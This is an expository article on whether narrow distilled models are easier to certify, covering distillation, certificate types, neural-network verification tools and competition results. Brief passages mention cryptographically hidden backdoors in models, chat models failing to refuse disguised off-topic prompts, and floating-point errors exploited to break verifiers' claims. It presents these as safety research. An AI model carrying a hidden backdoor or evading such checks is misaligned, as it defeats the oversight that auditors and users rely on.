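# Certifying and Evaluating Narrow Distilled Models Compared with General-Purpose Models

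## What distilled models are and what a certificate claims

A distilled model is a neural network trained to imitate another network, usually a much larger one. The larger network is called the teacher, the imitator is called the student, and the training is called knowledge distillation. Engineers usually distil models to cut costs. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, says that distillation saves 80% to 95% of the computing resources of a large frontier model and has the most practical value in narrow tasks with stable boundaries. For example, a hospital might distil a model that only sorts patients by urgency, and a carmaker might distil one that only keeps a car in its lane.

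A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and nobody fixes its uses in advance (regulators have written more exact definitions). Small single-task models are cheaper, and many people claim that an auditor can also check them more easily, put a limit on how they fail, and keep them contained. Judging that claim requires knowing what distillation transfers, what people mean by "narrow", and what an auditor would be promising by certifying a model.

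### How distillation works

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name, building on earlier work in which Rich Caruana and his collaborators had compressed a whole ensemble of models into one small one. They started from the fact that a trained classifier produces more than an answer. Take a triage teacher that reads a patient's form (age, pulse, temperature, oxygen saturation and so on) and sorts it as urgent, routine or self-care. The network first computes a score z for each label. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

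pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Suppose the scores for one form are 5 for urgent, 2 for routine and 0 for self-care. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. At temperature 4 the scores shrink to 1.25, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16. Urgent is the most likely label at both temperatures, but the other two labels together rise from about 5% of the probability to 43%. Their order shows that this patient looks more like a routine case than like someone who can stay at home. Probabilities of this kind are the soft targets, and they include information that is missing from an ordinary training label, which is just the word "urgent".

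To train the student, engineers run the teacher over a set of inputs at a raised temperature, record the soft targets, and adjust the student's weights until its own probabilities at the same temperature come close. Where they also have the true labels, they add a second term. In the form that Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, use, with Hinton's temperature correction written out, the loss on one example is

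loss = CE(y, q) + λ · T² · KL(p ‖ q)

The teacher's probabilities are p and the student's are q. The cross-entropy, CE, is minus the logarithm of the student's probability for the correct label y, computed at temperature 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the sum of pₖ · log(pₖ/qₖ) over the labels, computed at temperature T, and is zero only when the two distributions match. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with most of the weight on the KL term. Raising the temperature shrinks the gradients from the soft targets by a factor of about T², so multiplying by T² keeps the balance roughly constant when T changes. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

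A student that gives the same form the scores 5, 0 and 2 shows what the second term does. Its answer is right, but it ranks the other two labels in the wrong order. Its cross-entropy with the true label is 0.055, the same as a perfect copy of the teacher would get, so that term doesn't reveal the mistake. The divergence is 0.08 at temperature 1 and 0.85 at temperature 4, including the factor of 16. In Hinton's test on handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 errors, a smaller network trained on labels alone made 146, and the same small network with soft targets at temperature 20 made 74.

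A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so engineers can train a student to copy its teacher in two ways. They can train it on the teacher's probabilities for every next token, if they have access to them, or on text the teacher has written. Kim and Rush set out the second method in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). They train a teacher, have it generate an output for each training input, then train the student on those outputs. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) describes this as ordinary supervised fine-tuning on teacher-generated text. The student learns from one output per prompt instead of the teacher's probabilities (the soft targets). As Fang and colleagues note, the well-known example is the set of small models that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1. The text used to train these models included R1's intermediate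 reasoning steps.

An auditor can at least read such a training set, though reading it may not reveal what the student will learn from it. Both routes also have a weakness that sorting forms does not. During training, the student usually continues text from a reference answer, but in use it continues its own text, so an early mistake changes the input to every later step.

Fidelity is how closely a student's outputs match its teacher's, and it differs from accuracy. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reported students whose predictions differed a good deal from their teachers' even though they had the capacity to match them perfectly. In one experiment, adding artificial images to the training set raised fidelity but lowered accuracy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that no student agreed with its teacher 100% of the time, though on small datasets the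 students that agreed more with the teacher also gained more from distillation.

A certificate for the teacher does not cover the student, so an auditor has to examine the student itself. If the teacher is wrong on 2% of forms and the student disagrees with it on 5%, the student's error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 7%, and neither figure shows which forms the student gets wrong.

### Three senses of "narrow"

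"Narrow" can describe a model's training data, the inputs and outputs it is permitted, or its abilities, meaning everything that someone could get it to do with the right input or a little further training. These senses are easy to confuse, which is a serious problem because most of the safety argument depends on the model's abilities being narrow, while most of the evidence offered concerns its training data or its permitted inputs and outputs.

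The triage classifier takes a form with a dozen fields and returns one of three labels. A general chat model can do the same job if it is instructed to do triage and refuse everything else. Their permitted uses are equally narrow, but the classifier cannot return a recipe or computer code because the three labels are its only possible outputs. The chat model can produce both, and is restricted only by a plain-language instruction. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, gave 20 openly available chat models 21 single-purpose roles and found that, on average, the models failed to refuse about 12% of plainly off-topic questions and about 71% of disguised ones.

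The same confusion can arise with the classifier. Its builders may have made it by attaching a three-label output layer to a large pretrained language model. Its outputs would then be narrow, but the network would keep its broad capabilities, and anyone who replaced the last layer could use them.

Narrow training data does not guarantee narrow abilities, so a developer cannot show that a model can only do X by showing that it was trained only on X. In their 2015 paper, Hinton and colleagues removed every picture of a 3 from the student's training set. The student still classified most 3s correctly, and after the researchers corrected a single number (the built-in bias against answering "3"), it got 98.6% of them right. They then distilled a student on pictures of 7s and 8s only, and after a similar correction it classified about 87% of all test digits correctly. The students learned about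 the missing digits from the soft targets, since the teacher's probabilities for a 7 also indicate how much that 7 resembles a 3. These were tiny networks on an easy task, and the student had an output for every digit from the start.

### The parts of a certificate

Here, a certificate is an auditor's statement that a named model meets a stated property, over a stated set of inputs or uses, on stated evidence. For the triage classifier, the model is a particular file of weights. The property might be that the model never classifies a form with an oxygen saturation under 90% as self-care. The operating domain, meaning the set of inputs and conditions of use, might be complete forms from adults, with every field inside a given range. The statement "This triage model is safe" identifies the model but leaves out the property, the operating domain and the evidence.

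Certificates differ most in their evidence, and the strongest evidence is a proof. In formal verification, a computer program proves that the property holds for every input in the set, including combinations no tester would think of. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue for proof by repeating an old objection to testing, that it can reveal problems but never show that there are none. They add that checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so an auditor only has to trust the checking program, which may be a few hundred lines long. A proof covers only the property as written, so if 90% was the wrong threshold, patients are still at risk even though the proof is valid.

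A statistical bound is weaker and much easier to get. The auditor tests the model on a sample and states an upper limit on its failure rate, such as fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 forms, at 95% confidence. The bound allows some failures and doesn't identify which inputs cause them. It also depends on the sample resembling real use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention. This record supports a low failure rate only in the same operating domain, which can change even if the car stays the same. For example, human drivers may get used to autonomous vehicles and begin to drive more aggressively around them.

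The last kind is attestation, where the auditor states that the developer followed a process of documenting the data, looking for hazards, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Safety engineers take this very seriously. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the argument. They criticise developers of frontier AI for relying on tests at the point of release. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment) becomes a formality. An attestation on its own contains no failure rate, so a firm can complete every step and still ship a model whose error rate nobody knows.

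### The containment argument

The case for certifying narrow distilled models usually comes in pieces. Put together, it needs five premises:

1. Somebody can write down, for this function, which outputs are acceptable for which inputs.
2. Proofs or tests cover the inputs in that specification.
3. The student can do little else, and carries nothing hidden.
4. Use stays within the operating domain.
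5. The model that the auditor certified is the model that runs.

If all five hold, the auditor can evaluate the student and bound its behaviour. If one fails, the certificate may still be true, but it no longer describes what people rely on.

A narrow function most obviously helps with specification. Three labels and a dozen fields leave little room for dispute about what counts as an output, and a rule about oxygen saturation can be written in one line. But whether "the model harms no patient" is true depends on nurses, queues and ambulances as well as labels. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that such properties need a world model, a mathematical description of how outputs affect the surroundings. An auditor of a narrow model can often check only the outputs, which makes the certificate easier to write but leaves out the harm to patients that people cared about.

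The second premise separates the two kinds of model less than its supporters tend to assume. An auditor could run a general-purpose chat model on the same few thousand patient forms and get an equally good bound on triage errors. A small student does have the advantage if the auditor wants a proof, because the difficulty of proof depends heavily on the network.

Narrowness alone can supply the third premise, but only if "narrow" means narrow abilities. This premise is also the hardest of the five to check, because the auditor must show that something is absent. Dalrymple and colleagues mention an extreme case in which someone could plant a backdoor (a hidden response to a secret trigger) that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

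The remaining two premises concern how the model is used and deployed more than the network itself. If a clinic certifies its classifier for adults and then uses it in a new children's ward, it has left the operating domain even though the code is unchanged. The model that runs may also differ from the one that was certified. *SpecEval* (2025) cites audits showing that companies that offer models over the internet may serve quantized versions, with the weights rounded to save memory, without disclosing it. Such a change is easier to detect with a distilled student, which is often small enough to run on the owner's hardware, where anyone can compare the file with the one the auditor examined.

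### Who makes the argument, and the case for breadth

Businesses make this claim most loudly. Joel Carusone, an executive at the IT management company NinjaOne, writes in Computer Weekly's *Smaller, safer AI models may be key to unlocking business value* that task-specific models are easier to audit, govern and isolate. He offers no measurement of any of the three, and the piece is best read as a statement of what vendors believe or would like customers to believe. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia, makes a more careful and modest argument. Software agents repeatedly call a language model for a few kinds of job, so a small model trained to answer in one fixed format will be cheaper and will break the surrounding code less often. The paper lists distillation as one way to produce such a model. Predictable formatting is a real benefit,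 but it falls far short of a bound on the model's behaviour.

Safety researchers have a different motive. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) suggest that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities, have internal workings that are easier to understand, and be easier to verify. They also suggest that relying on narrow "tool AI" might lower the risk of losing control of AI, since acting autonomously in the world takes a wide range of skills. Eric Drexler's proposal to build advanced AI as many specialised services is similar. The paper rightly uses "may" throughout, because these are reasons for doing the research and its experiments don't test them.

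The same authors state the main objection in their first sentence, which is that the most competent systems in any particular domain are currently general ones. The best models at mathematics also know Roman history. If breadth helps make a model good at any one thing, then a narrow model is easier to certify but worse at its job, and a hospital might reasonably prefer the more competent model to the one that is easier to certify. The Nvidia paper describes a strong version of this objection, that the larger of two language models from the same generation will always do better on any single language task. It replies that the studies behind this view hold the network's design fixed and ignore fine-tuning on the task, and that agents break hard problems into pieces too simple for general understanding to matter. This reply is plausible for extracting dates from invoices, but much less so for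 triage, where the most important form may be the one that fits no pattern.

Distillation partly solves this problem because the breadth can go into the teacher. Engineers train a general model on everything, then transfer the one skill they want, which is why arguments for narrow models so often become arguments for distilled ones. But the student learns only the teacher behaviour that its training inputs bring out. *AI Insights* warns that as a task takes in more topics and styles, the training data becomes less likely to cover every edge case the student will meet in use. If nobody thought to give the teacher a rare form, the student may never have learned how the teacher would handle it, and the same oversight can easily leave that form out of the auditor's test sample.

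## What can be proved about a small network

To get a proof, an auditor has to state the property in the form "for every input that satisfies condition A, the output satisfies condition B." For the triage classifier, A might be that the patient's oxygen saturation is under 90% and every other field lies within its adult range, and B that "self-care" doesn't get the highest score. A program called a verifier then searches for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies A but whose output violates B. If it finds one, the property is false, and the auditor can examine that input. If it shows that no counterexample exists, the property is proved. The verifier may also run out of time before establishing whether the property holds.

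To rule out every possible form, the verifier has to analyze the network's weights rather than just run examples through the classifier.

### Why the problem is hard

Most of this work concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and outputs max(0, z), so it is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. For a fixed set of "on" neurons, the network reduces to a linear formula, and computers can solve large systems of linear inequalities quickly. But many neurons are on for some of the inputs that A allows and off for others.

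Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but finding one is as hard as 3-SAT and many other problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause might be "a or b or not c".

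A ReLU network can encode a 3-SAT puzzle. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or b or not c", the expression 1 − ReLU(c − a − b) is 0 when the clause is false and 1 when it is true. Each clause needs only one neuron, and the sum of these expressions is the number of satisfied clauses. Because the inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, the network computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the sum can reach the total number of clauses while these extra terms are all zero could solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

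NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a particular network may still be practical to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results on 100 networks that a researcher built from 3-SAT problems with known answers and up to 100 variables. Four of the thirteen competing tools solved all 100.

### How a verifier works

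Verifiers usually start with bound propagation. They take the range of each input and work forward through the layers, computing for every neuron a range that is certain to contain every value the neuron can take, but may be wider than necessary. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) presents this as a form of abstract interpretation, a theory software engineers already used to check ordinary programs without running them.

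The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has two neurons. When x is between −1 and 1, each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound doesn't show whether y is always at most 1.5. It is too high because it adds the maximums of both neurons, and no single input gives both, since the first needs x = 1 and the second needs x = −1.

The verifier can now split the problem at x = 0. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron is off and y = x, which is at most 1. For x between −1 and 0, the first neuron is off and y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y is never more than 1 and the property holds.

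Better bounds can sometimes make the split unnecessary. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both neurons gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1. Linear bounds like this are the core of α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true values add up from layer to layer, so α,β-CROWN still has to split.

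If the bounds leave k neurons undecided, each could be on or off, so splitting may produce 2ᵏ cases to check. That is 1,024 cases for 10 neurons, about a million for 20, and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Most of these cases never need to be checked separately, because verifiers compute new bounds after every split, which often settles further neurons, and they drop any case where the bounds already prove the property. In the two-neuron network, for example, there were four possible combinations, but one split settled both neurons. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes a tool, RefineZono, that also saves computation by using faster, looser bounds in the deeper layers and setting up an exact calculation only if the bounds are inconclusive.

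### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Given the position, heading and speed of another aircraft (the "intruder"), it gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers computed the best advisories in advance from a mathematical model of encounters and stored them in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware.

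In 2016 Kyle Julian and his colleagues explored replacing the table with a neural network. According to Katz and colleagues, developers first used a single network and later an array of 45, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and a value for the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation. It takes five numbers, passes them through six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total, and returns five scores, the lowest of which marks the best advice. Replacing the table with networks in this way is close to distillation, with the table as the teacher.

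Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered that insufficient for the networks, whose inputs are continuous, so there are always untested points between the tested ones. Their tool, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities. It starts from a guess that violates some of the constraints and fixes the violations one at a time.

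The two-neuron network above is also the running example in the Reluplex paper, where the task is to find an x between 0 and 1 that gives an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. It then raises the first neuron's output, that neuron's input and x to 0.5 in turn. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5, which its ReLU turns into 0, and all the constraints hold. Reluplex has found x = 0.5 without splitting on either neuron. In the aircraft experiments, it split on a neuron only after repairing it five times, and splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled all the others.

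This made a large difference. The researchers gave eight simple questions about two of the networks to existing solvers, with a limit of four hours. Two of the solvers answered none, two answered two each, and the best answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking 93 seconds for the slowest. The researchers then tested ten properties that an aviation engineer might care about:

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total running time |
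|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | all proved | 11 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
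| Consistent advice in a given region (three properties) | 1 each | all proved | 83 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | not given |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

Reluplex proved the property for 130 of the 171 combinations of network and property, found counterexamples for 36 and timed out on 5. The researchers decided that the 35 violations of the second property were acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so if they have just advised a turn, they may keep advising it when the intruder is far away. The decision may well be right, but the researchers learned what the specification should have been from the networks' failure to meet it. An auditor in the same position would have to write down the revised property and prove it.

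These proofs are a success for small networks and probably the best evidence for the containment argument's first two premises. But correct behaviour was unusually easy to specify, because engineers had derived the teacher, a table, from an explicit model of what the advice was for. They could say, without looking at any network, that a drone with an intruder directly ahead should never be told "clear of conflict". A hospital that distils a triage model from a large language model has no such starting point, because nobody has written down how the teacher is meant to treat each patient. Proving the ten properties also doesn't show that the networks match the table everywhere, or that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision.

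### What verifiers can do now

Verification has become much faster since 2017. The annual competition still uses the ACAS Xu networks, with 186 questions and a limit of 116 seconds for each. In 2026 three tools answered all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. On some of these questions, the original runs took days or never finished.

The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes eight teams and 25 sets of questions. The 2026 edition had eleven teams, 30 sets and 3,618 questions about 553 networks. Each question consists of a network, the two conditions and a time limit, and a wrong answer loses fifteen times as many points as a right answer earns.

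In the main track, α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits, answered 46%. Almost a third of the questions concern two tiny text classifiers, and α,β-CROWN answered all of those and 91% of the rest. The people who submit questions also choose how hard they are, often by removing easy ones or by adjusting how much the input may change. Neither the 94% nor the 91% is therefore a reliable estimate of an auditor's chance of getting a proof for a new network.

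The results for separate sets are more useful. These are α,β-CROWN's:

| Task | Parameters per network | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
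| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Some properties for aircraft parts require the predicted life to stay within an expected range when the sensor readings lie in given ranges, and others require the prediction to move in the right direction as the readings change. Other sets of properties concern power-flow limits in an electricity grid or the stability of a small quadrotor's controller. Most of the image properties require the label to stay the same when every pixel changes by a small amount.

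VGG-16, an image classifier, is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN could not settle 77 of their 200 properties. Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The network's design also matters, and so does condition A, because a smaller range of inputs leaves fewer neurons undecided. Some of the VGG-16 properties, for example, allow only a single pixel to change.

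Older results also show that incomplete verifiers, which may answer "don't know", can handle much larger networks than complete verifiers, which always reach an answer given enough time. Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, found that complete verifiers mostly could not handle networks with just 896 neurons within ten minutes unless the researchers first removed some of the neurons. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reported successful use of bound propagation, an incomplete method, on networks with up to a million neurons.

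The traffic-sign results are the most discouraging for certifying part of a self-driving car. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, and for 36 of them α,β-CROWN found altered images that changed the network's answer. The networks were quite accurate on ordinary test images, and the best classified 96% of German signs correctly. Researchers can train classifiers to make proofs possible, but this lowers their accuracy. One such network in the competition classifies 57% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. When each pixel could change by up to 8 steps out of 255, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was both correct and stable for only 35% of the photographs.

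### Transformers and language models

Language models are far larger than anything in the table. DeepSeek's R1, the teacher of the small models described earlier, has 671 billion parameters, nearly 5,000 times as many as VGG-16. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish parameter counts.

The design of language models is a separate obstacle. Almost all current ones are transformers, which use an operation called attention to determine how much each word should draw on the others. Attention multiplies computed values by each other, so it doesn't reduce to a linear formula even when the verifier has established which neurons are on. Normalisation layers add division and square roots. Researchers have worked on this for years, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) names DeepT as a tool for certifying transformers. But the vision transformers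 in the 2026 competition have only two or three layers, because the team that submitted them made them shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to handle them. They correctly classify about 60% of photographs in a ten-class task.

One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions. This result doesn't mean much yet, because the team that built the set had removed most of the images for which it could find a counterexample. A tool that answered "proved" every time, even wrongly, might never lose a point. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other sets.

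*Towards Verifiable Transformers*, by the independent researcher Somani (2026), is one of the more ambitious recent attempts to prove properties of a language model. Somani started with a transformer of about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, trained to close quotation marks and brackets correctly. For each task, he extracted the part of the network that performs it and proved four properties of that part over all 128 possible inputs. The extracted part gives the same answer as a simple reference program, keeps its answer when the input changes in irrelevant ways, needs each of its remaining connections, and keeps its answer when its final internal values shift slightly. Somani acknowledges that running all 128 inputs would have been enough to check the first property.

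At the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, he had to rebuild much of the network. He removed the normalisation layers, used a version of attention and an activation function that are easier to verify, and replaced the attention heads he wanted to keep with short programs. He could then verify, in 67 seconds, that a path with three connections chose between a single and a double closing quotation mark on 1,280 fixed prompts. For brackets, which are almost the same task, he found no exact circuit that left out any of the 144 attention heads. He concludes that at this scale we must build a network that we can verify.

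This is careful work, and Somani is frank about how little it covers. The proof concerns a choice between two tokens on a fixed list of prompts, in a model he altered for the purpose. It falls far short of a proof that a language model never gives dangerous medical advice, and nobody has even written condition B for that.

A narrow student is easier to verify only if it also has few inputs and a small, simple network. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, a few hundred neurons and no attention, and a triage classifier trained from scratch on a dozen fields could be similarly simple. If the triage classifier is built on a pretrained language model, the verifier still has to analyze the whole transformer.

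### What a proof leaves open

Most proofs about images concern small changes around particular examples. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* made this point about the whole field in 2021, and it still applies to much of the 2026 competition. In one set about indoor robots, the properties cover camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. Proving that a classifier's answer is stable around each of 100 scans covers 100 tiny regions and none of the space between them. The hospital wants to know about next week's scans, but for those the auditor can only make a statistical claim, based on the share of sampled scans for which the verifier succeeded.

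A model with few inputs can avoid this problem. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions, such as every position directly ahead within certain distances, and the rule about oxygen saturation would do the same for triage. Some competition sets go further. One contains twelve safety checks for simple control systems with two to six inputs. The checks cover every state in a bounded space, and α,β-CROWN resolved all of them.

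Image and text tasks also lack a formal specification. Nobody can write a formula over pixels that is true exactly when a scan contains a tumour, so researchers usually prove that the network's label stays the same under small changes to the input. If the original label is wrong, the proof shows that the network gives the same wrong label under all of those changes.

One way around this is to use another network as the specification. In one competition set, a generative network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier shows that the classifier classifies all of them correctly. In another, a generative network produces the view from an aircraft's camera, so that the property can refer to the aircraft's position on the taxiway instead of to pixels. This is a clever way to state a property people care about, but the proof covers only the images that the generator can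 produce, and real cameras also capture rain, glare and dirt.

The same difficulty affects the sentence classifiers, which are meant to recognise requests for medical advice and questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The researchers wrote several rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting lists, and checked whether the network classifies every point in the box correctly. They proved that it does for 418 of the 1,080 boxes, while the other 662 each contain at least one point that it misclassifies. It's hard to know how much these failures matter, because there may be no sentence that produces the 30 numbers at a failing point. The proofs don't cover the language model, so another rewording could still land outside the box.

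Rounding in computer arithmetic can make a proved property false for the program that actually runs. Many verifiers prove properties for exact real numbers, but networks run on floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. For example, let f(x) = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000. In exact arithmetic, f(x) equals x for every x between 0 and 1, so a verifier could prove that f(x) is at least 0.5 for every x between 0.5 and 1. But a 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven significant digits, so the computer rounds x + 100,000,000 to 100,000,000 and returns 0 for all of these inputs, which violates the property every time.

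Nobody would design such a network by accident, but smaller rounding errors can still change an answer that is close to a boundary. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that this weakness can be exploited in practice by finding inputs that break a verifier's robustness claims. Reluplex has the same weakness because it uses floating-point arithmetic, since exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and resets its equations if the error is too large, but Katz and colleagues say these precautions don't guarantee a correct result. The ACAS Xu results are therefore very strong evidence, but not quite proofs.

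The 2026 competition tightened its rules on counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Now the input must satisfy condition A exactly, and the organisers run the network themselves in a fixed software environment to check whether the output breaks condition B. If the output breaks it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but other tools that reported a proof are not penalised.

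The new rules settle disputes about counterexamples, but a proof that assumes exact real-number arithmetic still counts unless another tool finds an input that violates the proved property in the organisers' environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could have different results with other software or hardware. A certificate should therefore specify the software and the chip as well as the weights. Verifiers can account for rounding, and the developers of PyRAT, which came third, say that theirs does so on ordinary processors.

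Finally, the verifier may be wrong. In the main track, eight of the thirteen tools at least once gave an incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times and α,β-CROWN once. Vibecheck, the runner-up, had no such errors, although its developers had Claude Code, an AI programming tool, write it over two months. Tegmark and Omohundro argued for proofs because an auditor has to trust only a short checking program. The competition doesn't yet require tools to produce proofs that a separate program could check, though its organisers call this a longer-term goal. Until then, an auditor who gets the answer "proved" has to trust the whole verifier, or run several and see whether they agree.

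## Distilling a model so that it can be verified

If a network is too large or complicated for a verifier to handle, engineers can distil it into a simpler student network and verify that instead. This is the most direct form of the claim that distilled models are easier to certify, and researchers have tested it on networks for cars and drones.

### A steering network and its students

*Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents R4V, a tool for shrinking trained networks. An engineer specifies which layers to remove or shrink, and R4V trains the reduced network to imitate the original. The main test case was DAVE-2, a network that steers a car from camera images. Since the original trained model isn't public, the researchers used a version that others had trained on public driving data.

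They wrote ten properties, each about one test photograph. If no pixel changes by more than 2 steps of brightness, the steering angle must stay within 10 degrees of the angle recorded when the photograph was taken. They then used a verifier called Neurify to try to prove these properties for the original model and for a series of students. The error in this table is the average squared difference between the student's steering output and the original's.

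| Change to the original | Neurons | Error | Result on the ten properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82,669 | 0 | all unknown, about 20,000 seconds each |
| Two fully connected layers removed | 81,405 | 0.003 | all proved, under 3 hours each |
| Two convolutional layers removed | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 proved, 3 unknown, 1 timed out |
| Three convolutional layers removed | 74,045 | 0.008 | about 5,000 seconds each |
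| Four convolutional layers removed | 56,621 | 0.008 | all proved, under 3 hours each |
| Six layers of both kinds removed | 161 | 0.062 | about 30 seconds each |
| All but one computing layer removed | 11 | 0.062 | all proved, within seconds |

(A convolutional layer scans small patches of the image, and a fully connected layer combines all the values from the layer before.)

The researchers wanted an error under 0.01 and a verdict on every property within three hours. Three of the 16 students they tried met both limits. The original model's error against the recorded steering angles was 0.008, so a student with an error of 0.008 differs from the original about as much as the original differs from the human drivers.

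The student with the smallest error has only 1.5% fewer neurons than the original, yet Neurify proved all ten of its properties. Removing two convolutional layers eliminated almost four times as many neurons, but four properties remained unsettled. An engineer therefore has to search for a suitable student rather than simply pick a size. Distillation took about 11 hours on average, although the researchers think stopping early could shorten this a lot.

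The two smallest students show why fast verification is a poor goal unless we also measure how well a student does its job. One has 15 times as many neurons as the other, but both have an error of 0.062, and so does another student that kept only the fully connected layers. The most likely explanation is that all three give almost the same steering angle for every picture. A network whose answer doesn't depend on the picture is very easy to verify, because changing a few pixels can't change that answer. It would also satisfy all ten properties if the ten photographs came from fairly straight roads. Similarly, a triage student that always answers "urgent" provably never sends a patient with low oxygen home, but that proof doesn't show that it can tell which patients are urgent.

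Shriver and colleagues also distilled DroNet, a network of more than 475,000 neurons that predicts a drone's steering angle and the probability of a collision. They wrote 20 similar properties for it. DroNet has shortcut connections that the verifier ERAN couldn't process, so they removed the shortcuts and most of the layers. ERAN could then check each property of the student in about ten minutes, and they report that 8 were true and 12 were false.

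The 12 failures may not all be violations of the property. ERAN uses bound propagation to compute a range for the student's output, and the researchers checked whether that range lay inside the permitted one. If it didn't, the student might violate the property, or the computed range might be too wide. To confirm a violation, an auditor would need an altered image for which the student's output falls outside the permitted range.

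Another verifier, Planet, couldn't settle any of the 20 properties for the original DroNet within a day. For a student whose input the researchers had shrunk from 200 by 200 pixels to 10 by 10, it settled 3, with one proof and two counterexamples. Shrinking the input this much may make the network easier to verify, but 100 grey pixels are probably too few to show a power line.

These verdicts apply only to the students. It is still unknown whether DAVE-2 satisfies the ten properties, and it may correctly handle an image that a student gets wrong. A student's certificate is useful if the carmaker puts that student in the car, but worthless if the carmaker ships the original because it drives better.

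### Students chosen for their form

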